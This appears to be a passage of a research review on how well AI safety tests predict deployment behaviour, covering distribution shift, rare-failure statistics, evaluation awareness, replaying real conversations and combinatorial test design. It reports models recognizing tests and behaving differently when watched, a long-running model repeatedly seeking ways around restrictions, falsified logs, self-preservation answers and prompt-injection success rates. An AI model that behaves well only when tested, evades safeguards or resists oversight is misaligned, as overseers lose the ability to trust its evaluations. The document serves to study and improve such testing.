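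To test a larger shift, the team trained another model whose added 5% consisted only of health conversations. It did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly, and significantly worse on one. On coding tasks that are impossible without cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Jagadeesh and colleagues explain in a shorter account that the result surprised the researchers and partly motivated the study. In the reverse experiment, a model whose added conversations left out health and science still improved on health evaluations.

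These improvements are measured against another model, so they don't show that the model behaves safely. In a test of deceptive tool use, the model with the full set of traits misbehaved in 67.8% of cases, much less often than the comparison model (91.3%) but still too often to be called robustly safe.

Even tests of the same behavior could give different results. The model trained on the traits improved a great deal on one measure of cheating in impossible coding tasks, but on another measure the two models misbehaved about equally often, in 49.7% and 47.3% of cases.

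### Other explanations for the improvement

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the gains came from rewarding beneficial traits or just from training on new conversations. They trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. This is strong evidence that the gains depended on which behavior was rewarded.

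A model can also score better on safety tests by refusing more requests. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. The team therefore compared the two models only on cases that neither had refused. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Seven of the 20 evaluations in that average measure the traits the model was trained on, and the average gain on these was 0.20. On the other 13 it was 0.06. The gain was practically zero on a test of scheming (+0.002) and a test of deception in the model's written reasoning (−0.003). Refusals don't explain the overall improvement, but they may explain most of it on these two tests. The overall average could easily mislead a developer who cared mainly about scheming.

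The gains could also come from the model getting better at recognizing tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real use of OpenAI's products, so they should look less like tests. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points, compared with an implied average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Evaluation awareness could explain part of this difference, as could the choice of behaviors or a lack of room for improvement on the cases from real use. Jagadeesh and colleagues say the results make it less plausible that the gains come only from quirks of artificial tests, but don't rule out some effect of evaluation awareness.

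The trained model was also somewhat more capable, scoring 4.7 points higher on a set of graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on a software engineering benchmark. This eases the concern that safety training would make the model less useful, but greater capability may also have raised its scores on some of the alignment evaluations, such as those that reward factual accuracy.

### Many shifts or one trait

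How much the 44 improvements show about the next shift depends on how independent the 53 evaluations are. The evaluations differ on the surface, but Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that some may depend on the same underlying tendency. For example, a test of deceptive reasoning, a test of cheating at coding and the researchers' own conversations about truthfulness could all partly measure honesty.

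They see this as part of their hypothesis and not only as a weakness. If a few broad traits produce most aligned behavior, training those traits should help in many places at once, which is what they found. On this view, the evaluations confirm that the trait carries over to new subjects and formats, and it will probably carry over to the next subject or format too.

If the 53 evaluations mostly measure honesty, though, they are a less varied test, and the 44 improvements are closer to repeated measurements of one trait than to 44 separate successes. The improvements would then provide little evidence about failures with other causes. For example, an honest and careful coding agent may still delete the wrong files because it doesn't know that a folder is a junction.

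Scores on different evaluations were only weakly correlated, which is evidence against a single trait that explains most differences between OpenAI's models. Training could still move many scores together through a trait in which the earlier models hardly differed, but the gains were very uneven. Training on health conversations raised the score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks by 26.4 points, but raised the score on a general test of misalignment by only 3.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The training probably strengthened a shared tendency that matters a lot for some evaluations and very little for others. If so, the 53 evaluations are better evidence about a new shift than one test would be, but weaker evidence than 53 independent tests. The data don't determine how many independent tests they are equivalent to.

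The result also comes from one developer's models and training process. The error bars reflect the limited number of test cases, not how much the results would vary if OpenAI repeated the training. That variation could matter, given how much Dubiński and colleagues' results differed between training runs.

Anthropic's Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's result, because average scores can rise on most evaluations even if, within each one, the model's behavior improves in some situations and stays the same in others. But whether a system is safe in every situation on a list depends on the ones where its behavior didn't improve.

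### Further training as a shift

Developers and customers often continue to train a model after its safety tests, and this later training is itself a shift. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice and measured what happened to their earlier good behavior. They compared the model trained on beneficial traits with one that had not yet had any reinforcement learning:

| Evaluation | Drop without reinforcement learning | Drop after training on beneficial traits |
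|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |

The beneficial training would seem to give almost no protection if judged on health alone, but strong protection if judged on either of the other tests. The comparison can't show that the traits were responsible, because any reinforcement learning might have made the model harder to change. In a better-controlled experiment, the team used a prompt to push the models toward bad medical advice without changing the models themselves. The average score fell by 0.251 for the model with standard training and by 0.119 for the model trained on beneficial traits.

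Safety tests run before reinforcement learning may not predict which models the training will make more harmful. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 small open models with rewards from simulated users. Half of the users rewarded answers that pleased them in the short term even if the answers were harmful, such as encouragement to start smoking. The researchers measured how much more harmful each model became toward these users than toward the others.

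Larger models were less harmful when acting as a therapist (the correlation between size and harm was −0.84) but more harmful when acting as a general assistant that gave advice (+0.81). Further experiments traced the reversal to details of the environments, such as the therapist role and how openly the prompt identified vulnerable users. A study with only one of these settings could have reported with some confidence that larger models are safer or that they are more dangerous, depending on the setting.

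Most of the safety benchmarks that Eshuijs and colleagues examined did not predict which models would become harmful. A model's resistance to jailbreaks before the training was almost unrelated to its later behavior in all three settings. Sycophancy scores did predict harm in the advice setting, where less sycophantic models became much less harmful (a correlation of −0.87). In the therapy setting, the correlation was +0.31, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 11 models.

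## Rare failures and the step from tests to deployment

Even if deployment is exactly like the test, it usually involves far more episodes. The coding agent's 1,000 clean episodes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, so if its customers run a million episodes, as many as 3,000 could end in an unauthorized deletion. An agent that fails only once in 10,000 episodes has a 90% chance of passing the developer's test, but would still fail about 100 times in a million episodes. To be 95% confident of averaging no more than one failure per million episodes, the developer would need about three million clean test episodes.

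### How long it takes to test for rare failures

Engineers met this problem when software took over critical functions in aircraft. A common requirement for equipment that performs these functions is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider that figure reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

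Testing can't confirm that a system is this reliable. Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years. Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for six programs whose failure rates had fallen with each repair, and found that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last fault that had to be fixed. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest seldom show up at all.

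Littlewood and Strigini also asked what to expect of a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, if nothing else is known about it. On their assumptions, the chance of no failure in the next t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so there is an even chance of another failure-free period of the same length. With episodes in place of hours, the coding agent has a 50% chance of getting through its next 1,000 episodes without a failure, but only a 0.1% chance of getting through the next million. Someone with good reason to trust the agent beforehand can be more confident, but most of that confidence then comes from the prior reason and very little from the test.

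Computing later became cheap enough for much longer simulated tests. But doubts about the test itself become more important when tests are longer, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper. Running the coding agent through three million simulated episodes may be affordable, but if the scoring program can't detect a deletion that happens through a junction, it will record every episode with such a deletion as clean.

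Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

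### Forecasting failures that a test never saw

A test yields more information if it measures how close each case came to failing. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that got a safe answer once may get an unsafe one on the five-hundredth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces a given behavior its *elicitation probability*. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once is

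1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of a million prompts has a one in a million chance of producing an unsafe behavior, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will produce it, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

Most of the risk often comes from the few worst prompts, and a larger deployment will include worse prompts than a small test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The statistical theory of extreme values gives some reason to expect that, for large n,

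−log(−log Q(n)) ≈ c + d log n

for some constants c and d, which is a straight line when plotted against log n. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample and extend it to the size of the deployment.

They tested this method on prompts meant to elicit dangerous instructions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

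They also wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an AI assistant and forecast how likely the worst set was to make the model choose a harmful option, such as gaining power, in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no set in the small sample had made the harmful choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

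The extrapolation assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study shifts between the two, and they point out that attackers adapt and users find new uses. It also assumes that the line continues beyond the data, and their largest deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. If a sample contained no junctions, for example, even its ten riskiest tasks would not show how the coding agent handles them.

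### Why no safe test contains the last shift

Some differences between tests and deployment are accidents that evaluators could correct with more effort. But one difference may be impossible to remove, according to an argument that runs as follows:

1. Until evaluators trust an AI system, they have to test it where it can't do serious damage.
2. To be useful in deployment, the system needs enough access to the real world that it could do damage.
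3. Deployment therefore always brings a shift from harmless to dangerous situations, which no safe test can contain.
4. A capable system may notice signs of this shift.
5. A system that notices may behave well in tests and badly in deployment.

The argument gets its strength from the last two steps, because the first three apply to many technologies for which the difference between tests and deployment often doesn't matter. A crash test with dummies is good evidence about real crashes because the car can't react to the absence of passengers. Likewise, an agent that doesn't know a folder is a junction will make the same mistake in a copy of the project as in the original.

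The fourth step only requires the system to recognize a few real situations as real. It can misbehave in those and behave well whenever it is unsure. It might recognize them from a date later than any used in testing, or from signs that it has already been in use for months. Making most tests realistic is therefore not enough if deployment contains even a few unmistakable signals.

The fifth step requires a system whose good behavior depends on being tested, such as a reward-seeking model or one that hides its own goals. If developers had good evidence that their model was neither, the shift to dangerous situations would be much like any other shift. But developers usually get such evidence by testing the model, which raises the same problem. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* explains that developers can't directly measure how well a model tells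 tests from deployment without deploying it, and they can't safely deploy it until they know it isn't scheming.

The post's tentative solution is to give the task to trusted people assisted by language models. If they can't tell the test from deployment, an AI of roughly human-expert ability probably can't either. This would not cover AI systems well beyond human ability, which, according to the post, will probably recognize tests anyway.

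People also disagree about how much else changes when an AI gains a real chance to do great damage. The AI may also be more capable than any that developers have tested, and may have played a larger part in building its successors. If six such changes each had an independent 10% chance of defeating the safety measures, the measures would survive all six only 53% of the time. Optimists reply that most of these changes will probably come gradually and at different times, so developers can study them in weaker systems whose failures are survivable. That is a good reply for failures that developers can observe, but a weaker one for a system that has reason to hide its unsafe behavior until it can succeed.

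### How evaluation awareness changes test results

Language models already recognize many tests, and training can make them do so more often. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) reports that during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, OpenAI's o3 model became more likely to mention in its written reasoning that it was in an alignment test. The share of alignment tests in which it did so rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a similar rise in a small training run from which researchers had removed examples that mentioned evaluation.

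In January 2026, Apollo Research tested early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic as saying that Apollo found no egregious misalignment but that the model often reasoned about being tested. Apollo declined to assess the model's alignment from those results, which was reasonable given how often the model recognized the tests.

Evaluation awareness can make a model's behavior worse as well as better, so evaluators can't treat the misbehavior they measure as a minimum for deployment. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates cases where an open model, Qwen3-32B, thought a request was a test of its abilities from cases where it thought the request was a test of its safety. On a set of safety prompts, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought its abilities were being tested.

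Researchers can also try to suppress the awareness by altering a model's internal activity and see whether its behavior changes. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this did not increase self-preserving answers in either model tried. In one, they fell from 33.2% to 22.4% or 27.0%, depending on whether the researchers pushed toward or away from awareness. Both directions lowered the rate, so the intervention may simply have disturbed the model.

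OpenAI's results also varied by test. In one, the model learns that a high score will keep developers from deploying it. On this test, o3 misbehaved in 1.7% of runs at the end of capabilities training and 10.8% at release, while reasoning about grading or oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. In a test of falsifying logs, misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7% over the same period, and such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model in the second test learned to behave well for the right reasons or merely stopped writing about oversight.

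Evidence from inside the model could help to settle this. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a direction in the internal activity of six open models that separates test prompts from ordinary conversations. At each model's best layer, the direction ranked a random test prompt above a random conversation more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two Olmo models already had this direction before training on example conversations, though that training made it clearer.

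At least 93.9% of each model's answers made no mention of being tested, and the internal signal barely helped predict which answers would. Low rates of stated awareness are therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't recognized a test. But the internal signal isn't reliable enough to replace them, and it may partly reflect differences in topic and style between benchmark questions and ordinary chats.

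### Replaying real use

More realistic tests would make the fourth step of the argument harder for a model. Anthropic rewrote implausible scenarios by hand in Petri, its automated auditing tool, and added a program that checks realism. In a trial with ten models, both changes lowered the rate of evaluation awareness.

Developers can also use real conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take conversations that users had with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. Because the conversations are a random sample of ordinary use, the share of bad responses is a direct forecast of the new model's rate of misbehavior. After release, the developer can check the forecast against the rate in real use.

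A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of runs from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. In tests of alignment, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. On both measures, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations.

The team compared forecasts with the rates seen in real use for 20 kinds of misbehavior across three releases. When a rate changed by at least half, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. For kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, forecasts from replay got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts from the difficult prompts.

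Predicting that nothing would change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay did better on only 11 of the 20 kinds of behavior, and a test the team had planned in advance found no overall advantage. Replay was more useful where behavior did change, doing better in 8 of 11 such cases. Its worst error was on the model's habit of using web search as a calculator while acting as if it had looked something up. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. The main cause was that the simulated product differed from the real one. With a perfect copy of the real product, the largest error for any behavior would have been about 2.5-fold, so much of the problem may be fixable.

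The coding agent is harder to simulate because its next step depends on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an untested agent act on the real ones could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original run, a copy of the code and records of similar tool calls. A judge model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. This is encouraging, but a model that can't tell which of two runs is simulated might still recognize some real situations with confidence.

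Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with five newer OpenAI models. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, close enough to separate common failures from rare ones. But for six kinds of misbehavior involving tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. A public collection of short chats therefore doesn't reliably predict how a coding agent will behave.

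Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several developers by how often a judge found any fault in their WildChat responses. For 11 models, this ranking closely matched Petri's (correlation 0.973). Petri is used to test for severe misbehavior, so the fault rate in ordinary chats may reflect a broad tendency toward safety. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common, minor faults, in which case the match is weak evidence about rare, severe ones. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

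Replay can miss rare failures, as any sample can. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million (the chance is about 10%). Old conversations also can't include uses that only the new model makes possible.

### Gradual release and the long-running model

Developers who release a system gradually expect some failures to appear only in use, and they try to catch them while use is still small. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, each doubling of total use has an even chance of passing without a failure. Going from 1,000 episodes to a million takes about ten doublings, so at least one failure is almost certain. But a developer who stops at the first one may have a single deletion to repair instead of 3,000. This works only if the developer notices the failure and people can recover from it.

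Self-driving cars have expanded in this way. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the mileage reported by Waymo, a self-driving taxi company, grew from 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 to 20.9 million miles in 2024, or about eight doublings. The stakes were still high at each stage, because two notorious crashes in the industry were enough to reduce public confidence.

Gradual release can expose a shift that tests missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI gave the model to a limited number of staff and monitored its use. It behaved in ways that the existing evaluations, designed for shorter tasks, had not captured. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Sometimes each action looked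 acceptable, but together they led to a result that nobody would have approved.

The shift here was in task length. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so good behavior in the first hour was a poor guide to behavior much later. Regenerating the next response in old conversations would probably have missed this too, because the failures took many steps to develop and the earlier models hadn't been so persistent.

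OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to keep track of its instructions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can stop it. It then replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. These replays used known failures, so they are weaker evidence about new kinds of failure.

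OpenAI then restored limited access and reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in several weeks of use. With no other information, Littlewood and Strigini's rule gives an even chance that the safeguards will go another several weeks without a serious circumvention at the same level of use.

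## Which shifts to test, and how many, for a stated claim

OpenAI discovered the failures of its long-running model only when staff gave it longer tasks than the existing evaluations covered. A developer who had listed task length as a likely difference between testing and use could have varied it beforehand. The findings so far suggest a procedure for making such a list and turning it into tests:

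1. State the claim, including the failure rate it tolerates and the conditions it covers.
2. List the properties that may differ between training and deployment.
3. For each proxy the system might have learned, find a shift under which the proxy and the intended rule lead to different behavior.
4. Vary the strength of the shifts, and combine them.
5. Keep some whole families of shifts out of development until the final test.
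6. Report the result for every shift, including the worst.

### The claim and its operating domain

To be testable, the claim that the coding agent is "safe with files" needs a failure rate and the conditions under which it applies. A testable claim would be that this version of the agent deletes files without permission in at most 0.1% of episodes, on tasks of up to an hour at one named company. The developer should set the tolerated rate before seeing any results, based on how much harm a failure does and how many episodes the customers will run.

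Makers of self-driving cars write down such conditions as an *operational design domain*, which lists the roads, speeds, weather and times of day they designed the system for. Outside that domain, the car has to stop safely or hand control to a person. The coding agent's domain could list operating systems, tools, permissions and the longest task allowed. Leaving a hazard out of the domain can take less work than testing how the agent handles it. If the software around the agent blocks every deletion through a junction, the developer can test the block instead of the agent's judgment.

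But a developer can exclude only hazards that somebody has thought of, and it can be hard to notice when a system leaves its domain. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time and has a camera that shows the correct side. After a double shift, the agent starts on the left only 30% of the time and its camera is mirrored. The camera still shows "left" 70% of the time, so a monitor that checked only the agent's observations would not detect the change until the agent moved.

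### What can change, and when

The five kinds of change that Wibowo and colleagues distinguish are a good starting point for the list of properties. They also separate changes between training and testing from changes that happen while the system is already running. These are possible examples for the coding agent:

| What changes | Different from the start | Changes during use |
|---|---|---|
| Starting situation | The project contains a junction | Later tasks start from a reorganized project |
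| What the agent observes | File listings don't mark junctions | A tool begins to cut off long listings |
| How the agent runs | The model runs at lower numerical precision | Precision drops when the servers are busy |
| How the world responds | Deleted files skip the recycle bin | A colleague starts editing the same files |
| What earns reward | The company forbids deleting temporary files | The user withdraws permission halfway |

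A deployed agent may receive no reward, so the last row gives changes in what counts as acceptable.

A model's success rate can depend on when a shift happens. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 robot control models in simulation on tasks with written instructions, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. It used 22 shifts that are in place before an episode starts and 20 that arrive partway through. One model succeeded in 56.7% of episodes when the target container was in an unusual place from the start, but in only 29.2% when the container moved during the episode. With camera changes, the same model did better when the change came partway through (60.8%) than when it was there from the start (6.3%), perhaps because the robot had already done some of the task by then.

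The strength of each shift matters too. Wibowo and colleagues reanalyzed published results for PIE-G, a robot vision method. PIE-G lost about 24% of its training performance under mild color changes and 30% under strong ones. When the camera moved, it lost 17% under mild changes and 81% under strong ones. Someone who had tested only the mild versions would have thought camera position was the smaller problem.

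### Choosing shifts that separate the rule from a proxy

A long list of properties allows more tests than anyone can run. To choose among them, the developer can write down each rule the agent might plausibly have learned and look for a situation where following it would lead to a violation:

| What the agent may have learned | A shift that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Leave files under version control alone | Tasks with files outside version control |
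| Ask before using the delete command | Tasks where overwriting a file destroys it |
| Ask when a person is there to answer | Overnight tasks where nobody replies |
| Do what the grader rewards | Tasks where the agent believes that the grader and the user want different things |

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* begins with comparisons of this kind. When researchers removed the object that a robot was supposed to pick up, models made the same grasping motion anyway, and they moved in nearly the same way when the instruction was meaningless text. We would expect this from a model that repeats familiar motions rather than following its instructions. The paper treats these observations as a reason for systematic tests, not as proof that the models had memorized their training.

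Some tests should also cover properties that no known proxy depends on, because the developer's list of proxies is probably incomplete. It makes sense to pick these properties at random.

### Testing combinations without testing all of them

Testing shifts one at a time may not be enough, because a model that passes each one can still fail when they coincide. Five of the robot models succeeded in 69.6% to 99.2% of episodes under each of four single shifts, but in 9.2% to 12.9% when two or three of these shifts coincided. The drop is larger than independent failures would produce. One model succeeded in 87.5% of episodes under one shift and 99.2% under another, so with independent failures it would have succeeded in about 87% under both together, but it succeeded in 12.9%.

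The results are suspiciously uniform, though. A model that succeeded on exactly one of the eight test tasks would score 12.5%, so these combinations may have made most of the tasks impossible rather than exposed a weakness in the models.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten properties with two settings each have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Software engineers instead use a *covering design*, a small set of tests that includes every combination of any two settings, or any three. For example, three properties of the coding agent's work have eight combinations, but four environments are enough to include every pair of settings:

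| Environment | System | Instructions | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linux | Explicit | Short |
| 2 | Linux | Vague | Long |
| 3 | Windows | Explicit | Long |
| 4 | Windows | Vague | Short |

Windows appears with both kinds of instruction and both task lengths, and the same is true of every other setting. But no environment has a long task with vague instructions on Windows, so the design would miss a failure that occurs only when all three are combined.

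The savings grow with the number of properties. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, cover every combination of three settings among ten two-way properties with 13 tests instead of 1,024. In general, if n properties have v settings each, covering every combination of t settings takes a number of tests roughly proportional to

vᵗ × log n

Adding properties to the list therefore costs little, while covering larger combinations costs a lot.

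Covering designs work well for ordinary software because most bugs involve few settings. Kuhn and colleagues describe a NASA application in which 67% of failures involved only one setting, 93% involved at most two, and 98% involved at most three. They warn, however, that testing only pairs can miss 10 to 40% of bugs or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six settings for very strong assurance, though this does not guarantee that testing will find every defect.

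It is unclear how far this carries over to AI systems. *TestifAI* (2026), which tests neural networks under combined disturbances, notes that covering designs assume most failures require only a few interacting factors. Ordinary software also tends to fail every time the settings that trigger a failure occur together, whereas an agent may fail in only 1% of episodes. Each of the four environments in the table would therefore need hundreds of episodes.

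The guarantee also depends on how the tester divides up the properties. *M³-Test* (2026), on systems that answer questions about pictures, gives the example of treating "image variant" and "text variant" as the only two properties, in which case covering every pair means testing every combination. Separating the type of change from its strength allows a smaller set of tests, but that set covers less.

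*RACC* (2026) applies the idea of pairs to safety prompts by checking which pairs of safety-related concepts occur together in a model's internal activity on a test set. This measure can show a gap in the tests, but high coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests will find failures. *M³-Test* cites evidence that tests can activate more of a network's neurons without detecting more defects, so it evaluates tests by the failures they expose.

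### Random sampling and deliberate search

A developer can draw shifts at random or look for those most likely to cause a failure. A random sample supports a statement about the whole population, such as the 5% bound on bad companies after 59 good ones, but it often misses rare problems. If 1% of shifts are bad, 59 random draws will miss them all 55% of the time. A search ten times as likely to pick a bad shift on each try would miss them all 0.2% of the time after 59 tries.

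However, the results of a search can't be converted into a failure rate. If ten of 59 deliberately chosen companies turn out to be bad, that doesn't mean 17% of customers are at risk. If none are, the developer knows only that a search with this much effort found nothing.

One way to measure how well a search detects proxies is to train copies of the agent to follow known proxies and count how many the search exposes. Højmark and colleagues checked their test for reward-seeking similarly, using models they had trained to please a known party. If a search exposes 19 of 20 planted proxies, it will probably find others like them, but it may still miss a proxy of a different kind.

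Testers can combine these methods. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) uses a covering design for settings with a few distinct values and a search for continuous settings. According to the paper, testers usually add random tests to a covering design, because a fault may depend on an interaction among more settings than the design covers.

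*STELLAR* (2026) sets up a comparison of search, random testing and designs that cover combinations of four features, on applications built with language models. It groups similar failures before comparing the methods, which matters because a search can find the same problem many times.

If the developer fixes a problem that a search found, the results from the earlier random sample apply only to the old version of the agent, so the claim about the population needs a new sample.

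### Keeping whole families of shifts unseen

A kind of shift that played no part in development is a stronger test than a new task under a familiar kind of shift. Leaving out one image style at a time, as DomainBed does, is an example of the stronger test.

An experiment in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* held out tasks but not kinds of shift. The researchers gave one model ten demonstrations on each of eight tasks, under shifts such as obstacles and camera changes, and then tested it on other tasks under the same kinds of shift. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Success with obstacles rose from 19.8% to 96.3%, but success with camera changes rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. This is good evidence that a learned response to obstacles carries over to new tasks. It doesn't show how the model would perform under a kind of shift absent from the demonstrations.

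Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, held out more. They studied attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads while working, such as an email or a database record. Language models wrote the environments, which are small working programs for purposes such as hospital billing. They used 60 environments for training and 28 for testing, although a product-review system for online shops appears by name in both lists. They also tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark from other researchers. After training, the success rate of attacks on one open model fell from 36.1% to 18.1% in the 28 test environments and from 29.2% to 18.3% on AgentDojo.

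The team then trained a copy of the model on three styles of attack and tested it on three others. Attacks succeeded 26.9% of the time, compared with 37.2% before training. Training without any attacks had already lowered the rate to 28.8%, so practice with attacks may account for less than two points of the ten-point drop. The full drop is therefore not strong evidence that resistance to one attack carries over to another. Every test of a held-out family needs a comparison with a model trained without attacks.

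Generated environments are also cheap. Mou and colleagues report an average cost of about 59 cents each, so 299 would cost less than $200. But their generator used ideas from two existing collections of tasks, so anything missing from both could be missing from all 299 environments.

For the coding agent, the developer could hold out all cases involving links and shared storage until the final test. If the agent fails and the developer then trains it on such cases, the next final test needs a different family of cases.

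### Reporting each shift and the worst case

An average over shifts can hide the worst result, which matters most. When Mou and colleagues attacked OpenAI's GPT-5 with six styles of hidden instruction, the least effective style worked 1.2% of the time, the most effective worked 59.1% of the time, and the average was 39%. A developer who had tested only the least effective style would have thought the model nearly immune to such attacks.

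However, the worst of many results is partly bad luck. If an agent's true failure rate is 0.1% on each of 100 shifts, testing it for 1,000 episodes per shift will produce an average of one failure per shift, but there is about an 85% chance that at least one shift will have four or more failures. Running fresh episodes on the worst shift will show whether it is really worse than the others.

Safety benchmarks seldom provide this much detail. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, 81% test only risks that the designers specified in advance, and 68% use single questions and answers rather than longer interactions. Only five were in the category for well-documented problems that safety tests tend to ignore, which includes distribution shift. They classified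 the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

Yu and colleagues suggest weighting test scores by how often each kind of request occurs in real use. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones. Such requests made up about 0.05% and 0.14% of real conversations, so the estimated exposure per 100,000 queries is about one case for self-harm and seven for hateful or toxic requests. This weighting suits a claim about an average, but it would be misleading for a rare request that could lead to a catastrophe.

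Yu and colleagues also propose safety margins like those used in engineering, treating the measured failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment. But deliberately difficult tests can produce more failures than ordinary use, so the measured rate isn't always a lower bound. And if the tests find no failures, multiplying the measured rate by any margin still gives zero. It would be better to apply the margin to the upper confidence bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, that bound is about 0.3%, and a tenfold margin would raise it to 3%, although there are no data yet on whether ten is the right margin.

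### Three claims about the coding agent

The amount of testing depends heavily on what the developer wants to claim. These figures are for 95% confidence and assume that the tests produce no violations for the first and third claims, and no bad companies for the second:

| Claim | What to test | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| At one company, the agent deletes files without permission in at most 0.1% of episodes | Random tasks from that company's work | About 3,000 episodes |
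| At 95% of companies on the customer list, it does so in at most 1% of episodes | Random companies from the list | 62 companies, 300 episodes each |
| Working unsupervised, it destroys irreplaceable data at most once in a million episodes | The agent together with its permissions and backups | About three million episodes, if testing alone must support the claim |

For the first claim, a single held-out shift can be enough if it is the shift to the company in question. If one violation occurs, the number of episodes needed rises to about 4,700. The result covers the company's ordinary work with this version of the agent, but not an attacker, a new file system or a later version of the model.

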